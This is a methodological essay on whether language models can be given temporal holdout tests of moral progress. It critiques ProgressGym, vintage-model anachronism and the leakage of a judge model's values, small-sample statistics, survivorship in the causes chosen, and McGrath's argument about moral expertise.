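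$$\text{score}(e) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C}\cos(e, c) - \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I}\cos(e, i)$$

where *C* is a set of 18 words for concern, such as "care" and "sympathy", and *I* is a set of 11 words for indifference, such as "apathy" and "neglect". The cosine is the measure of closeness that the Berkeley team used to rank materials. If "sister" has an average cosine of 0.20 with the first set and 0.12 with the second, its score is 0.08. The researchers then put the scores on a common scale within each decade.

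The scores rose from the 1830s to the 1990s, and they rose more for marginalised people than for family and ingroup words. The trend held when the researchers allowed for a general rise in positive language, but it was modest (standardised slope 0.12). Differences between groups were much larger, with family words averaging 1.48 over the whole period and outgroup words averaging −0.49.

The measure can also score concern as indifference. A campaigner who wrote that the country neglected its elderly would push the score for "elderly" toward indifference. The list of concern words includes "concerning", so a dry account of the laws concerning paupers could push their score toward concern. Leach and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss nuance and context. *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, for example, is thought to have changed attitudes by describing slavery vividly, which requires no words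 for concern.

Ramezani, Stellar and colleagues (2026), in *Historical reconstruction of human moralization with word association and text corpora*, started instead from the words people say come to mind when they see another word. Many people connect "smoking" with "unhealthy", "addiction" and "bad", for example. Nobody collected such answers in the 1850s, so their system, HistMoral, estimates them from the words that occurred together in old texts. It covers more than 20,000 concepts over 150 years of American English. Its estimates of how morally relevant a concept is and of how positive or negative it is each correlated at about 0.67 with answers collected between 2011 and 2018. This is a reasonable check for recent decades, but it can't show how accurate the estimates are for the nineteenth century.

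The team found that countries and groups on the losing side of international conflicts had slightly more negative moral scores than those on the winning side. Writers may have condemned the losers for good reasons, but the scores could also partly reflect who won. If they do, later text is a less reliable answer key.

### Why a description is not a holdout test

None of these three studies is a temporal holdout test, because none has a system predict something it hasn't seen. Xie and colleagues traced "slavery" through every decade with data from the later decades already available. To turn their method into a test, someone could freeze the embeddings at 1850 and have a system list the fifty concepts whose moral standing it predicts will fall most by 1900. The baseline might be the concepts that had fallen most in the previous fifty years. Ramezani and colleagues call their analysis retrospective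 and mention predicting future moralisation only as something better historical data would make possible.

The choice of concepts can also introduce hindsight. A researcher who studies slavery and democracy already knows that opinion on both changed enormously. The 84 words in the study of moral concern needed vectors in every decade from the 1830s, so the list couldn't include a concept first named in 1900. The Berkeley team had the same difficulty with topological insulators before 2011, but in ethics the missing words may be the most interesting.

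### How ProgressGym works

Qiu and colleagues collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022, almost all in English. They took the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, a language model Meta released in 2024, and trained each further on the text of one century at a time. This gave them 18 historical models, two for each of nine centuries, to stand in for the people of those periods.

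To compare the models' values, the team asked them thousands of questions about moral choices and worldviews and reduced each model's answers to a list of 19 numbers. One number might measure how strongly a model preferred not to deceive, and another how much weight it gave to loyalty. The cosine between two models' lists measures how similar their values are.

ProgressGym sets three tasks, each of which moves through history one century at a time:

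- In PG-Follow, an AI system learns from the preferences of each century's model and has to match the values of that same century.
- In PG-Predict, it gets the same kind of information but has to match the values of later centuries too.
- In PG-Coevolve, the influence runs both ways. The AI system learns from the historical model, which then receives further training on the AI's answers. The score depends on how closely the resulting "human" values match those of later centuries.

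PG-Predict is the closest to a holdout test. Its input is a set of moral questions, each with two possible answers, and a record of which answer each century's model has preferred so far. The system's output is its own set of 19 numbers after training on those preferences. The answer key consists of the corresponding numbers for the historical models. The score is

$$U = \sum_n \sum_m \max_{k \ge m} \cos(a_n, h_k)$$

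where *a*ₙ is the AI system's list after century *n* and *h*ₖ is the historical model's list for century *k*. For each century *m*, the formula takes the system's best match with that century or any later one. A match with a late century therefore counts many times, and a match with an early century counts only a few.

Suppose there are just three centuries, and a system that has reached the second matches it perfectly but has a similarity of 0.8 with the first and third. The best matches from each century onwards are 1, 1 and 0.8, for a total of 2.8. A system that matched the third century perfectly would get 3, so the first system would get 93% of the full score without predicting anything.

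### The baseline algorithms and their scores

Qiu and colleagues tested two kinds of algorithm. A "lifelong" algorithm trains the system on the current century's preferences and makes no attempt to look ahead. An "extrapolative" algorithm extends the recent trend in each preference and trains on the result. In the simplest version, the team's formula works out as

$$\tilde{s}_{n+1} = 2s_n - s_{n-1}$$

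where *s* is +1 if that century's model prefers the first answer and −1 if it prefers the second. If the preference changed from −1 to +1 between the last two centuries, the forecast is 2 − (−1) = 3, a strong preference for the new answer. If it was +1 in both, the forecast is +1 again.

In the second case, where the preferences from recent centuries all agree on a question, the extrapolated preference agrees with them. The same is true of the more elaborate version, which extends a curve two centuries ahead. These algorithms can strengthen or reverse a change that has already begun, but they can't forecast the first change on a question. This is a serious limit, because a test of moral novelty would be meant to detect that first change.

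The team combined each algorithm with two standard ways of training on preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to score answers, and the system learns to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the system on the preferred and rejected answers themselves. An "iterative" version continues from the system trained on the previous century, and an "independent" version starts afresh each time. These are the PG-Predict scores for the 8-billion-parameter models:

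| Algorithm | Version | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong | iterative | 23.3 | 31.7 |
| Lifelong | independent | 16.8 | 31.3 |
| Extrapolative, one century ahead | iterative | 5.1 | 31.3 |
| Extrapolative, one century ahead | independent | 27.2 | 31.0 |
| Extrapolative, two centuries ahead | iterative | 18.1 | 30.1 |
| Extrapolative, two centuries ahead | independent | 29.5 | 29.8 |

Qiu and colleagues give the full score as 45. (The formula would allow 81 if it compared nine systems with nine centuries, so the benchmark presumably uses fewer of the pairs.)

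The algorithm with the best score followed only the present and did not extrapolate. With DPO, every extrapolating algorithm did slightly worse than its lifelong equivalent. With RLHF, extrapolation sometimes helped a great deal, but training sometimes damaged a system so badly that it could no longer answer questions, and the team scored those rounds as zero. Some of the large gaps between RLHF scores may therefore reflect how often training broke a system. The team calls these results exploratory.

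The success of following has at least two possible explanations. One is that values drift at random, in which case this century's values are the best available forecast of the next century's, and no algorithm should beat following. *Does the Arc of History Bend Toward Justice?* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) proposes testing whether values drift at random or move in a consistent direction. Another is that all the historical models had nearly the same values to begin with, which would also make following do well.

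The table also lacks the baseline that would make it easiest to interpret, the score of a model that received no training on preferences. That score might be high, because two unrelated lists of 19 random numbers between 0 and 1 have an average cosine of about 0.75, and 31.7 out of 45 is about 0.70. The comparison is rough, because the team rescaled the cosines in some of its charts and may have done so here.

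### Modern values in the historical models

PG-Predict fails as a holdout test mainly because its training data was never limited to text from before a cutoff date. Llama 3 was trained on a vast amount of modern text before it was trained further on thirteenth-century text, and further training doesn't erase what a model has already learned. The training data for the "thirteenth-century" model, and for every other century's model, therefore included the arguments against slavery and for votes for women.

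The team introduced more modern influences when preparing the data. Mistral-7B, another modern language model, corrected scanning errors and translated older or foreign writing into modern English. GPT-4 helped choose the moral questions, some of which came from a modern survey that sorts people's views into traditional, modern, postmodern and "integrated". One question asks what you would do after missing a graded assignment at university, a situation that would have been unfamiliar to most people in 1250.

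An example in the paper suggests that much of the modern model remains. Asked about the relation between God and the King, the larger thirteenth-century model replied that "In many monarchies, the King is often considered to be appointed by God". This describes the belief as other people's, as an encyclopedia would, whereas a thirteenth-century bishop would more likely have stated it as his own.

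The team found that the models for all nine centuries gave very similar answers to some basic moral questions, and suggested that parts of morality have been fairly stable through history. That may be right, but all nine models began as Llama 3, so they would resemble each other even if the people of those centuries had disagreed sharply. The answer key has the same problem as the input, because it comes from these models, not from a record of what people believed. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to train a model from scratch for each period.

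Qiu and colleagues report that their models have limited ability to reflect historical trends in values, and that they trained a second set to try to improve this. They also call new concepts a basic challenge for their approach, because extending old trends can't easily produce an idea that nobody had. A fixed list of 19 numbers couldn't record such an idea even if a system proposed it. Other researchers can submit better algorithms to a public leaderboard, although Hugging Face's *ProgressGym* page lists some of its functions as under construction.

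### Can a modern model forget the present?

Making a modern model behave like a vintage one would be much cheaper than training a vintage model from scratch. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) tested whether this works in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* They gave GPT-4o passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, told it the date, and asked it to continue them in the same style. A smaller model they had trained to date texts then estimated when each continuation was written.

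They compared these estimates with those for real passages using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and increases as they differ more. GPT-4o scored 0.310 with one example in the prompt and 0.350 with twenty, so more examples didn't help. GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, scored 0.006.

Fine-tuning on about 2,000 period passages seemed to solve the problem, giving a version of GPT-4o-mini a score of 0.002. Because a program that dates prose may detect only style, Underwood and colleagues also used human judges. They chose 250 passages on topics that people now understand differently, such as beriberi, a vitamin deficiency that writers then often blamed on a fungus. For each question, experts tried to pick the real passage from four answers, which included one from the fine-tuned model and one from each of two unmodified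 models. They chose the real passage 56% of the time and the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time. If they had been unable to tell the fine-tuned answers from period prose, they would have chosen the two about equally often.

These results are only indirect evidence against ProgressGym's historical models. Qiu and colleagues trained on far more old text than Underwood and colleagues did, which may have removed more of the modern influence. ProgressGym's models could still produce text that sounds convincingly old but reflects modern assumptions.

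Moral assumptions are also hard for judges to check. In an earlier round, three experts marked answers as plausible or implausible for 1914. They agreed 79% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance. They found the task difficult, struggling with questions such as "How ethnocentric is ethnocentric enough to be plausible for 1914?"

Underwood and colleagues tentatively conclude that reliable simulation may require training on period text from the start, which they describe as the only method guaranteed to avoid anachronism. The guarantee is too strong, because other vintage collections contained misdated documents and introductions added later. The guarantee also covers only the first stage of training.

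### How a judge can pass on its values

Levine and colleagues wrote that the conversational version of talkie was made without modern chat transcripts or instruction data, but its training used modern Claude models as a judge and a conversation partner.

In ethics, such a judge can pass on modern values without a single modern fact reaching the model. Suppose someone asks a 1930 model whether a married woman should give up her job when work is scarce. The model writes two answers, one saying yes and one saying no. Both use arguments that people made at the time. A modern judge, asked only which is the better answer, prefers the second, and training makes answers like it more likely. In theory, this kind of training moves the model towards

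$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \propto p_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where *p*(*y*) is the probability of answer *y*, *r*(*y*) is how much the judge likes it, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. If the model at first says no 10% of the time, and the judge's preference for that answer is worth 3 on the scale of *r*/β, the odds rise by a factor of *e*³, or about 20. The model now says no about 69% of the time.

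A tester who later saw that answer might mistake it for moral foresight. When talkie's output named Franklin Roosevelt as president, anyone could identify the leak by looking up the date. No such check works for the view that married women should keep their jobs, because some people already held it in 1930. The judge changed how often the view appears in the model's answers, and searching the training text would not reveal that change.

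Training answers restricted to old wording, like TypewriterLM's, can still reflect modern views if modern models help to choose them. The selection can favour passages from old books that modern readers find agreeable.

One could measure the effect directly by giving a model the same moral questions, written as unfinished sentences, before and after its conversational training. Even so, Underwood and colleagues suspect that some anachronism may be unavoidable, because no authentic conversation exists between someone from 1914 and someone from the twenty-first century.

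### Moral questions for a vintage model

*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes a study in which a model supplied the verdict in unfinished sentences such as "For a man and a woman to have relations before they are married is". For eight items based on old survey questions, the researchers compared the direction of the model's verdicts with the earliest survey results they could find. The two agreed on five. Coin tosses would match at least five of the eight results about 36% of the time, so this is very weak evidence of a match.

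The surveys also came later than the model's own period. The question about premarital sex dates from 1969, and no survey from the 1930s covered these topics. The researchers therefore used the later results as a rough substitute for earlier opinion, and they say that agreement is evidence about the model's "voice". The comparison cannot show whether agreement with the 1969 survey means that the model represents its own time or that it predicted later opinion, which would count as a success in a holdout test.

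This appears to be the closest anyone has come to a moral test of a vintage model. No known rediscovery test has required such a model to produce a moral idea that people reached only after the model's cut-off date, though someone may have run one without publishing it.

### Asking modern models about present taboos

In an informal test, an experimenter asked modern models where present-day morality might be wrong. The experimenter gave them a historical case in which a taboo had protected religious belief, then asked which current taboos might deserve similar questioning. The prompt excluded views that any large group already defends openly. The experimenter focused on taboos on speech rather than action to find out whether training a model to be harmless stops it from reasoning about such subjects.

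Five models, three from Anthropic and two from OpenAI, each answered ten times. The experimenter marked every answer as a genuine taboo, a false positive or a repeat. The rule of thumb was whether it would feel uncomfortable to tweet a statement that broke the taboo. By this standard the models often succeeded, although GPT-4o did badly.

One person judged the answers, and there was no human baseline. The marking also measured only whether a taboo exists. The experimenter acknowledged that a model could list ten real taboos without being able to tell which of them are mistaken. The experiment also had no cut-off date, so the models may have remembered lists of taboos that people had already published. One reader of the results had already come across people openly questioning each of the examples.

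## Earlier statements, few cases and no baseline

That reader's objection also applies to the most famous moral advances in history. Suppose moral realists are right, and everyone agrees that slavery was wrong, that women should have the vote and that people shouldn't torment animals. A tester could then mark a model's moral claims as true or false. But a temporal holdout test would still be hard to run. People had stated most of these claims long before they were widely accepted, there are few such cases, and there is no obvious baseline to compare a model's score with.

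### Old claims that succeeded late

Around 380, Gregory, bishop of Nyssa in what is now Turkey, preached on a verse of Ecclesiastes whose speaker boasts of buying slaves. In the translation in Early Church Texts' *Gregory of Nyssa*, he accuses the slaveholder of breaking God's law, which gave people authority over animals but not over each other. He asks the buyer, "For how many obols [small Greek coins] did you value the image of God?" Gregory sees nothing that could make a master the owner of a slave, because both breathe the same air, suffer the same diseases and face the same judgement after death.

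According to *The ‘Whole Humanity’* (Hart, 2009), no other known ancient text condemns slavery as fiercely as Gregory's sermon. Scholars disagree about how far Gregory meant to go, since he never tells his listeners in the sermon to free their slaves, but he clearly says that nobody may own a person. Even earlier, in the fourth century BC, Aristotle mentioned people who thought slavery was contrary to nature. Britain passed its law abolishing slavery in most of its empire in 1833, more than fourteen centuries after Gregory's sermon.

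In 1688 four men from Germantown, Pennsylvania, sent a protest against slavery to their fellow Quakers. They appealed to the golden rule, that we should treat others as we want to be treated, "making no difference of what generation, descent, or color they are" (Empire and American Religion, *Germantown Protest*, 2026). They also argued that people who buy stolen men are no better than the thieves, and asked whether the slaves had as much right to fight for their freedom as their owners had to keep them enslaved.

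The National Park Service's *Germantown Quaker Petition Against Slavery* describes the petition as the first protest against African American slavery by a religious body in the English colonies. Minutes reproduced by ExplorePAHistory show that the Quakers' quarterly meeting referred it to the yearly meeting as "a thing of too great a weight for this meeting to determine". No level of the church acted on it, according to Teaching American History's *The Germantown Quakers Protest Slavery*. The United States abolished slavery 177 years after the petition.

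The best-known early statement about animals is a footnote by the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*. He hoped that animals might one day acquire the rights that humans had tyrannically denied them, and wrote that the question that matters is "Can they suffer?", not whether they can reason or talk. He had no objection to killing them for food, but he wanted laws against tormenting them. He did not present the concern as new, since he thought Hindu and Muslim law had already taken some account of animals' interests.

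Documents like these are also hard to date for a test. Bentham had his book printed privately in 1780 and published it in 1789, so a tester with a 1785 cut-off date would have to decide whether to count it as already existing. The Germantown protest was largely forgotten until 1844. A collection of everything printed by 1800 would leave it out, even though it was more than a century old by then.

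### New claims, new arguments and new uptake

"Moral progress" may mean that someone made a new claim, that someone found a new argument for an old claim, or that many people came to accept it. *The Effects of Slavery on Enslaved People and Eighteenth-Century Antislavery Arguments* (Jorati, 2025) examines an argument that condemned slavery for the damage it did to the character and abilities of enslaved people. The conclusion was old by the eighteenth century, but the argument drew attention to a different kind of harm. Some writers also used it to oppose immediate abolition, arguing that slavery had left people unfit for freedom, so freeing them at once would hurt them.

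Duelling is an example of uptake without a new argument. A review in The New York Review of Books of a book by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah suggests that the traditional moral and legal arguments against duels gained force because social class and public opinion had changed.

Holdout tests are best at dating uptake, because laws and surveys have dates. They can date an argument only roughly, because a tester has to recognise the same argument in different words. The most a tester can show about a claim is that it was absent from the frozen input. No search can prove that somebody was first, though one earlier text can refute it, so careful writers add limits such as "by a religious body" or "still known to us".

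This matters more if the claims that later succeeded were rarely new at the cut-off date, as Appiah suggests in a 2010 newspaper article, *What Will Future Generations Condemn Us For?* He lists three signs that later generations will condemn a practice: people have already heard the arguments against it; its defenders appeal to tradition, human nature or necessity instead of offering moral reasons; and its supporters avoid learning facts that would trouble them. If the first sign is reliable, an answer key made of successful causes will consist mostly of claims that were already in the input. For example, a model with a cut-off date of 1800 could condemn slavery and match the laws of 1900 without saying anything new.

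Moving the cut-off date back to before the first statement would not work for slavery, because the date would have to be before Aristotle, and far too little text survives from then to train a language model. A test could instead ask for a new combination of published ideas, which is how Swanson reached his fish-oil hypothesis. A model might combine the golden rule with reports of the slave trade, as the Germantown Quakers did. That would be a fair test if the training text contained both ideas but not the conclusion. But by the time people had printed enough English to train a model, many of them had already reached that conclusion.

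### Too few items

History doesn't offer many large moral changes with clear outcomes, and a small number of items makes it hard to distinguish skill from luck. If a test has *N* independent items and the chance of getting each one right is *p*, the standard error of the score, its typical variation from luck alone, is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

Someone guessing on 200 two-option items has a probability of *p* = 0.5 of getting each one right, so the standard error of their score is √(0.25/200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The models that Luo and colleagues tested on BrainBench averaged 81.4%, which is 31.4 points, or almost nine standard errors, above chance. That is too far for lucky guessing to explain.

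Now suppose a tester finds 12 moral changes and turns each into a question with two options. The standard error at chance rises to 14.4 points. With so few items, it is better to count the possibilities exactly. Twelve coin tosses have 2¹² = 4,096 equally likely sequences, and the chance of getting at least *k* right is

$$P(X \ge k) = \frac{1}{4096}\sum_{i=k}^{12}\binom{12}{i}$$

| Right answers | Sequences with exactly this many | Chance of at least this many |
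|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 1/4096 = 0.02% |
| 11 | 12 | 13/4096 = 0.3% |
| 10 | 66 | 79/4096 = 1.9% |
| 9 | 220 | 299/4096 = 7.3% |
| 8 | 495 | 794/4096 = 19.4% |

By the usual 5% standard, a model needs 10 right, because the exact probability of getting at least nine right by chance is 7.3%. A bell curve approximation puts that probability at about 4%, since 75% is 1.73 standard errors above chance, so someone who used the standard error might wrongly accept nine.

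Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn against error bars based on the bell curve for this reason. In their simulations, intervals that should have included a model's true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time, even with 100 items. If a model gets everything right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, even if there were only 12 questions. For a model that gets 10 out of 12 right, the Wilson interval, one of the methods they recommend, runs from 55% to 95%.

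A test this small would also miss real ability. A model with the BrainBench average of 81.4% accuracy would get at least 10 out of 12 right only about 61% of the time. A model with the neuroscientists' accuracy of 63.4% would pass about one time in eight. And if fifteen models all guessed independently, there would be a 25% chance that at least one passed.

### One rule could answer most of the questions

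The calculation above assumes that a guesser tosses a new coin for every question, but a model may apply the same outlook to all of them. Suppose each of the 12 questions asks whether a reform that helped an excluded group later succeeded, and the right answer is always yes. Someone who tosses a single coin to decide whether to answer yes to everything or no to everything will get 12 out of 12 half the time, whereas the table would put the chance of that score at 1 in 4,096.

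Guang Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured a milder version of this effect in mathematics tests. (This is a different Qiu from the one behind ProgressGym.) Some of these tests create many problems from one template by changing the names and numbers. When Qiu drew 100 problems from 100 templates, a model's score typically varied by 2.7 percentage points between draws. With ten problems from each of ten templates, it varied by 9.2. The standard correction, called the design effect, is

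$$\text{deff} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where *m* is the number of items from each source and ρ measures how strongly results on items from the same source go together. Dividing the number of items by the design effect gives a rough number of independent items.

In Qiu's mathematics problems, ρ was about 0.74. Suppose 12 moral questions fall into three families of four, such as slavery, women's rights and animals, and have the same ρ. The design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.74 = 3.22, so the 12 questions carry about as much information as 3.7 independent ones. Even a perfect score on four independent questions wouldn't meet the 5% standard, because a guesser gets all four right one time in sixteen. Nobody seems to have measured ρ for questions like these, and it could be much lower. Qiu found a ρ of only about 0.04 for coding tasks from the same software project.

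Abolition, votes for women and laws against cruelty to animals all fit the rule "extend equal concern to an excluded group". Bentham already applied this rule in his footnote. He wrote that the French had discovered that black skin was no reason to abandon someone to a tormentor, and suggested that people might one day think the same about the number of an animal's legs. A model could copy the rule from him and predict many later reforms, so the baseline should be the score the rule would get on its own, instead of 50%.

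Strimling, Vartanova and Eriksson (2022) tested a rule close to this one on American opinion in *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change*. Their rule is that an opinion gains support if it is easier than its opposite to defend with arguments about harm, fairness and liberty. This is broader than equal concern, since it also covers questions like drug use, which need not involve excluding anyone. To apply the rule, the researchers asked people which arguments supported each side of an issue. They recorded their own predictions before the next wave of a national survey came out, so the test was prospective.

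The rule correctly predicted the direction of change for 68% of 60 opinions, compared with 60% for extending past trends and 50% for guessing. Its score rose to 76% when the researchers left out 14 opinions connected with the murder of George Floyd and the attack on the US Capitol, but they chose to do this after seeing the results. It was no better than past trends at predicting the size of the changes across all 60 opinions. The opinions fall into 21 themes, so the 68% is less certain than it would be if all 60 were unrelated. Still, a language model that got the direction right 65% of the time would have done worse than this rule, which needs only a short questionnaire.

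The same idea did fairly well across 33 issues in 94 societies. In *Global directions of change in moral norms*, Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025) found a correlation of 0.63 between how strongly these arguments favoured an opinion and how fast it gained support. This test was less demanding, because the changes had already happened when people rated the arguments, and the raters may have found it easier to think of fairness arguments for views that had gained support. The clearest exception was equal rights for immigrants. People thought the arguments strongly favoured equal rights, but support fell overall in the 25 countries with data. The issue was also one of the plainest cases of extending equal concern to an excluded group. A model that predicted the fall would have shown an ability that the rule lacks.

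To compare a model with the rule, the tester should look at the items where only one of them is right. Suppose the rule gets 41 of 60 items right and a model gets 45, with the model alone right on eight and the rule alone right on four. If the two were equally accurate, there would be a 19.4% chance of the model being right on at least eight of those 12 items, so its four-item lead could easily be luck.

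The rule is also vague about who counts as excluded. Gregory defended slaves by saying that God had given people authority over animals, so the same sermon could support extending concern to slaves and oppose extending it to animals. In GOOD's *What's the Present Day Equivalent of Slavery?*, a collection of writers' responses to Appiah's article, Ezra Klein and Matt Yglesias chose industrial meat production, while Ross Douthat chose abortion and argued that it fitted Appiah's signs well. Someone applying the rule to abortion could count either the foetus or the pregnant woman as excluded. The tester therefore has to write down the rule's answer to every question before looking at the outcomes, or hindsight will make the baseline seem better than it was.

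### Causes that failed

A list of abolition, women's suffrage and animal protection includes only causes that succeeded. Suppose reformers in 1900 backed 40 causes and people today accept 15 of them. A model that approves of every cause would get a perfect score on a test of those 15, but it would get only 37.5% on all 40, which is worse than the 50% expected from coin flips.

A fair set of items would include eugenics and Prohibition. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, and in 1927 the US Supreme Court upheld a similar law in Virginia. More than 60,000 Americans were sterilised under such laws. Many supporters were progressive reformers who also wanted better public health and safer workplaces, so a model couldn't have identified the mistake just by checking which side called itself progressive. The equal-concern rule would have rejected eugenics, so a tester would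 mark the rule wrong using an answer key from 1927 and right using one from today.

Appiah mentions Prohibition as a cause that was hard to tell apart from movements like abolition at the time but later came to seem misguided. The national ban on alcohol took effect in January 1920, and American women won a constitutional right to vote that August. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union had campaigned for both. An answer key written in 1925 would record both as successes, but the country repealed the ban in 1933. The equal-concern rule gives no clear answer on Prohibition, because campaigners wanted to protect the wives and children of drunken men, while their opponents defended personal liberty.

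Repeal shows that the country rejected the ban, partly because of how it worked in practice, but not that the campaigners were wrong about the harm that drink did to families. Even a tester who believes in moral truth would have to say whether the item is about the duty to protect families or about a particular law.

Historians could reduce hindsight bias by drawing causes at random from the party platforms, petitions and reform society resolutions of a chosen year before checking what became of each cause. Other historians would then record the outcomes. Old survey questions have a similar advantage, because the pollsters wrote them without knowing which side would win. But pollsters ask about disputes that people already know about. A test of moral novelty should also include moral claims that nobody had made, and these would not appear in a survey or a party platform.

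### Building a list of candidate claims

The Berkeley team could compare its predictions with random materials because the abstracts supplied a finite list of formulas. A tester who wanted a similar comparison for moral claims could try to build the list mechanically, by combining 20 kinds of agent (such as parents and governments), 50 acts (such as feeding and imprisoning) and 30 kinds of beneficiary (such as children and horses). Putting each combination in the form "this agent has a duty to do this for that beneficiary" would give 30,000 claims. The tester would remove those that people already accepted at the cut-off date, ask a model to choose 50 of the rest, and see whether its choices did better than 50 random ones.

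This would at least produce a base rate, but the tester could change it at will. Suppose that 30 of the 30,000 claims later win wide acceptance and that the tester has removed only a handful of claims from the list, so the base rate is about 0.1%. If one of the model's 50 choices is a hit, its hit rate is 2%, about 20 times the base rate. Adding 50 silly acts, such as alphabetising and varnishing, would double the number of claims without adding any hits. The same 50 choices would then have a hit rate about 40 times the base rate.

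The tester could ask readers who don't know the outcomes to remove claims that make no sense, then compare each of the model's choices with claims the readers found equally plausible, much as the Berkeley team did with its band-gap comparison. But the readers would be modern, and a duty to protect a river may seem more sensible to them than it would have to readers in 1850.

Hindsight can also enter through the vocabulary. Someone writing the list today might include future generations and ecosystems among the beneficiaries because people now argue about duties to them. Taking words only from text written before the cut-off date would prevent this, but it would also exclude ideas that had no name yet. For example, the term "sexual harassment" came into use in the 1970s. An older list could have combined an employer, an unwanted advance and an employee to describe behaviour that many people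 already considered wrong. But that combination would have missed the newer claim that the behaviour was a form of discrimination for which the employer could be responsible.

A list of duties also leaves out the reasons for them. Gregory's sermon and the Germantown protest would both support the entry "owners have a duty to free slaves", though the sermon relies on the image of God and the protest on the golden rule. A model that found a third argument would get no credit for it. The list would be most useful for testing whether a model can predict which known kinds of duty will gain acceptance. Even then, the tester would have to merge entries that express the same duty in different words, or one successful reform could count as many correct predictions.

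## Why later agreement is not an experimental result

A larger set of causes and a better baseline would make a moral holdout test fairer, but the testers would still have to mark it against what people later thought. The case against treating such a mark as an experimental result has four steps:

1. A score shows that a claim is correct only if the answer key depends on whether the claim is correct, by some route other than the judgements under test.
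2. In science, the later record can end in a measurement, and the reading on the instrument doesn't depend on what earlier papers said about the sample.
3. In ethics, the later record consists of laws, surveys and books, which record what people came to judge about the same question.
4. So a match between a model's moral claim and the later record shows that two sets of judgements agree. To conclude that the claim is correct, the tester needs a further premise, that the later judgements are more likely to be right than the earlier ones.

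That premise may be true, but the score can't establish it. Bayes' rule makes the gap precise. If *C* means that the claim is correct and *A* means that the later record agrees with it, then

$$\frac{P(C \mid A)}{P(\neg C \mid A)} = \frac{P(A \mid C)}{P(A \mid \neg C)} \times \frac{P(C)}{P(\neg C)}$$

The first fraction on the right determines how much the agreement should count. Suppose a quick laboratory test passes 90% of good thermoelectrics and 5% of poor ones. The fraction is then 18, so passing the test moves a material from even odds of being good to odds of 18 to 1. Engineers can find both percentages by trying the test on samples whose quality they have measured in another way. Nobody can do the same for moral opinion, because nobody has established which moral claims are correct without relying on moral opinion. If opinion would have shifted the same way whether or not the claim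 was true, the fraction is 1, and agreement does not change the odds.

### Attention backed by measurement

The main score in the Berkeley materials test also counted later human attention, but anyone who doubts a hit can make a sample and measure it, so we can find out how often the count is wrong. If a laboratory measured 100 hits and found 60 good thermoelectrics, we would know that the count was right about 60% of them.

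If a tester took 100 moral claims that later won acceptance and asked how many were correct, the only way to find out would be to consult more people, better-informed people, or philosophers, which would add more opinions to the record.

Measurement also involves judgement, since someone has to decide that the voltmeter works and the contacts are sound. But those judgements are about the equipment, and a chemist who thinks a compound is hopeless will get the same reading from it as one whose career depends on its success.

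### Moral experts and weather forecasters

Sarah McGrath made a closely related argument in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Expertise* (2008), which Cosker-Rowland reconstructs in detail in *Companions in Guilt Arguments in the Epistemology of Moral Disagreement* (2019). Suppose you believe something that another person denies. McGrath argues that you don't know it if you have no more reason to think that they are mistaken than that you are. Any reason to think the other person is mistaken also has to be independent of the dispute, so you can't just repeat the thinking that led you to your belief. McGrath holds that we usually have no such reason on contested moral questions, such as the death penalty or eating meat, so our beliefs about them are not knowledge.

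She allows two exceptions, for a widespread consensus on your side and for the agreement of experts. Most people can't assess the evidence for evolution themselves, but they know that biologists accept it. She argues that the second exception doesn't help in ethics because we can't tell who the experts are. We can test a weather forecaster by checking whether it rained on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain, and people who disagree about everything else in meteorology can agree that it rained. There is no agreed list of outcomes for testing moral philosophers or priests. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, quotes McGrath's requirement of an "independent check, one not itself subject to significant controversy".

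A moral holdout test tries to build a track record like the forecaster's for a model, but the column for outcomes contains opinions.

King (2011) argues in *McGrath on Moral Knowledge* that McGrath's key premise is poorly supported and probably false. The premise is that we have no more reason to suspect our opponents than to suspect ourselves. In reply, McGrath conceded that the abolitionists had good reason to think themselves better placed than their opponents, because large financial interests in the slave trade had probably skewed those opponents' judgement. Sherman points out that we have no independent check showing that money distorts moral views. But we know it distorts judgement on other subjects, and it would be odd if ethics were exempt.

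I find this reply the most useful for a tester, because evidence about how people reached a view can count against it even when nobody can test the view itself. A record written by people who profited from slavery deserves less weight than one written after the profits had gone. But showing that slaveholders were biased doesn't establish that their critics were right. McGrath also asks whether any present dispute has one side that so clearly depends on bad arguments, false information or bias.

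The exception for consensus has its own difficulty, because if numbers count, it isn't obvious why only the living should be included. Nearly everyone now agrees that slavery is wrong, but Killoren suggests in *Moral Intuitions, Reliability and Disagreement* that most people throughout history whose moral judgement we should respect may have found it acceptable. Sherman gives two answers. The first is that the world's population has grown enormously since the nineteenth century, while approval of slavery has collapsed, so the historical majority is uncertain. The second is that the views that survive in writing come mostly from the powerful, who gained most from slavery. The second answer also raises a concern about holdout tests, since a model trained on the text available in 1780 would see very little writing by the enslaved people who could have explained what was wrong with slavery.

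Jason Decker and Daniel Groll object that McGrath's standard would stop us from knowing even the age of the Earth. Some pastors hold that the Earth is less than 10,000 years old and that God planted the fossils to make it look older, so the fossil record isn't a check that everyone accepts. Cosker-Rowland answers that this theory adds a supernatural agent without explaining anything more, and that even believers in a young Earth accept that we should prefer simpler theories, other things being equal. The example also suggests that McGrath asks for too much by requiring a check to be uncontroversial. Fossils don't depend on the judgements of the biologists who use them, even if somebody refuses to accept them as evidence, but nobody has found a similarly independent check for moral judgements.

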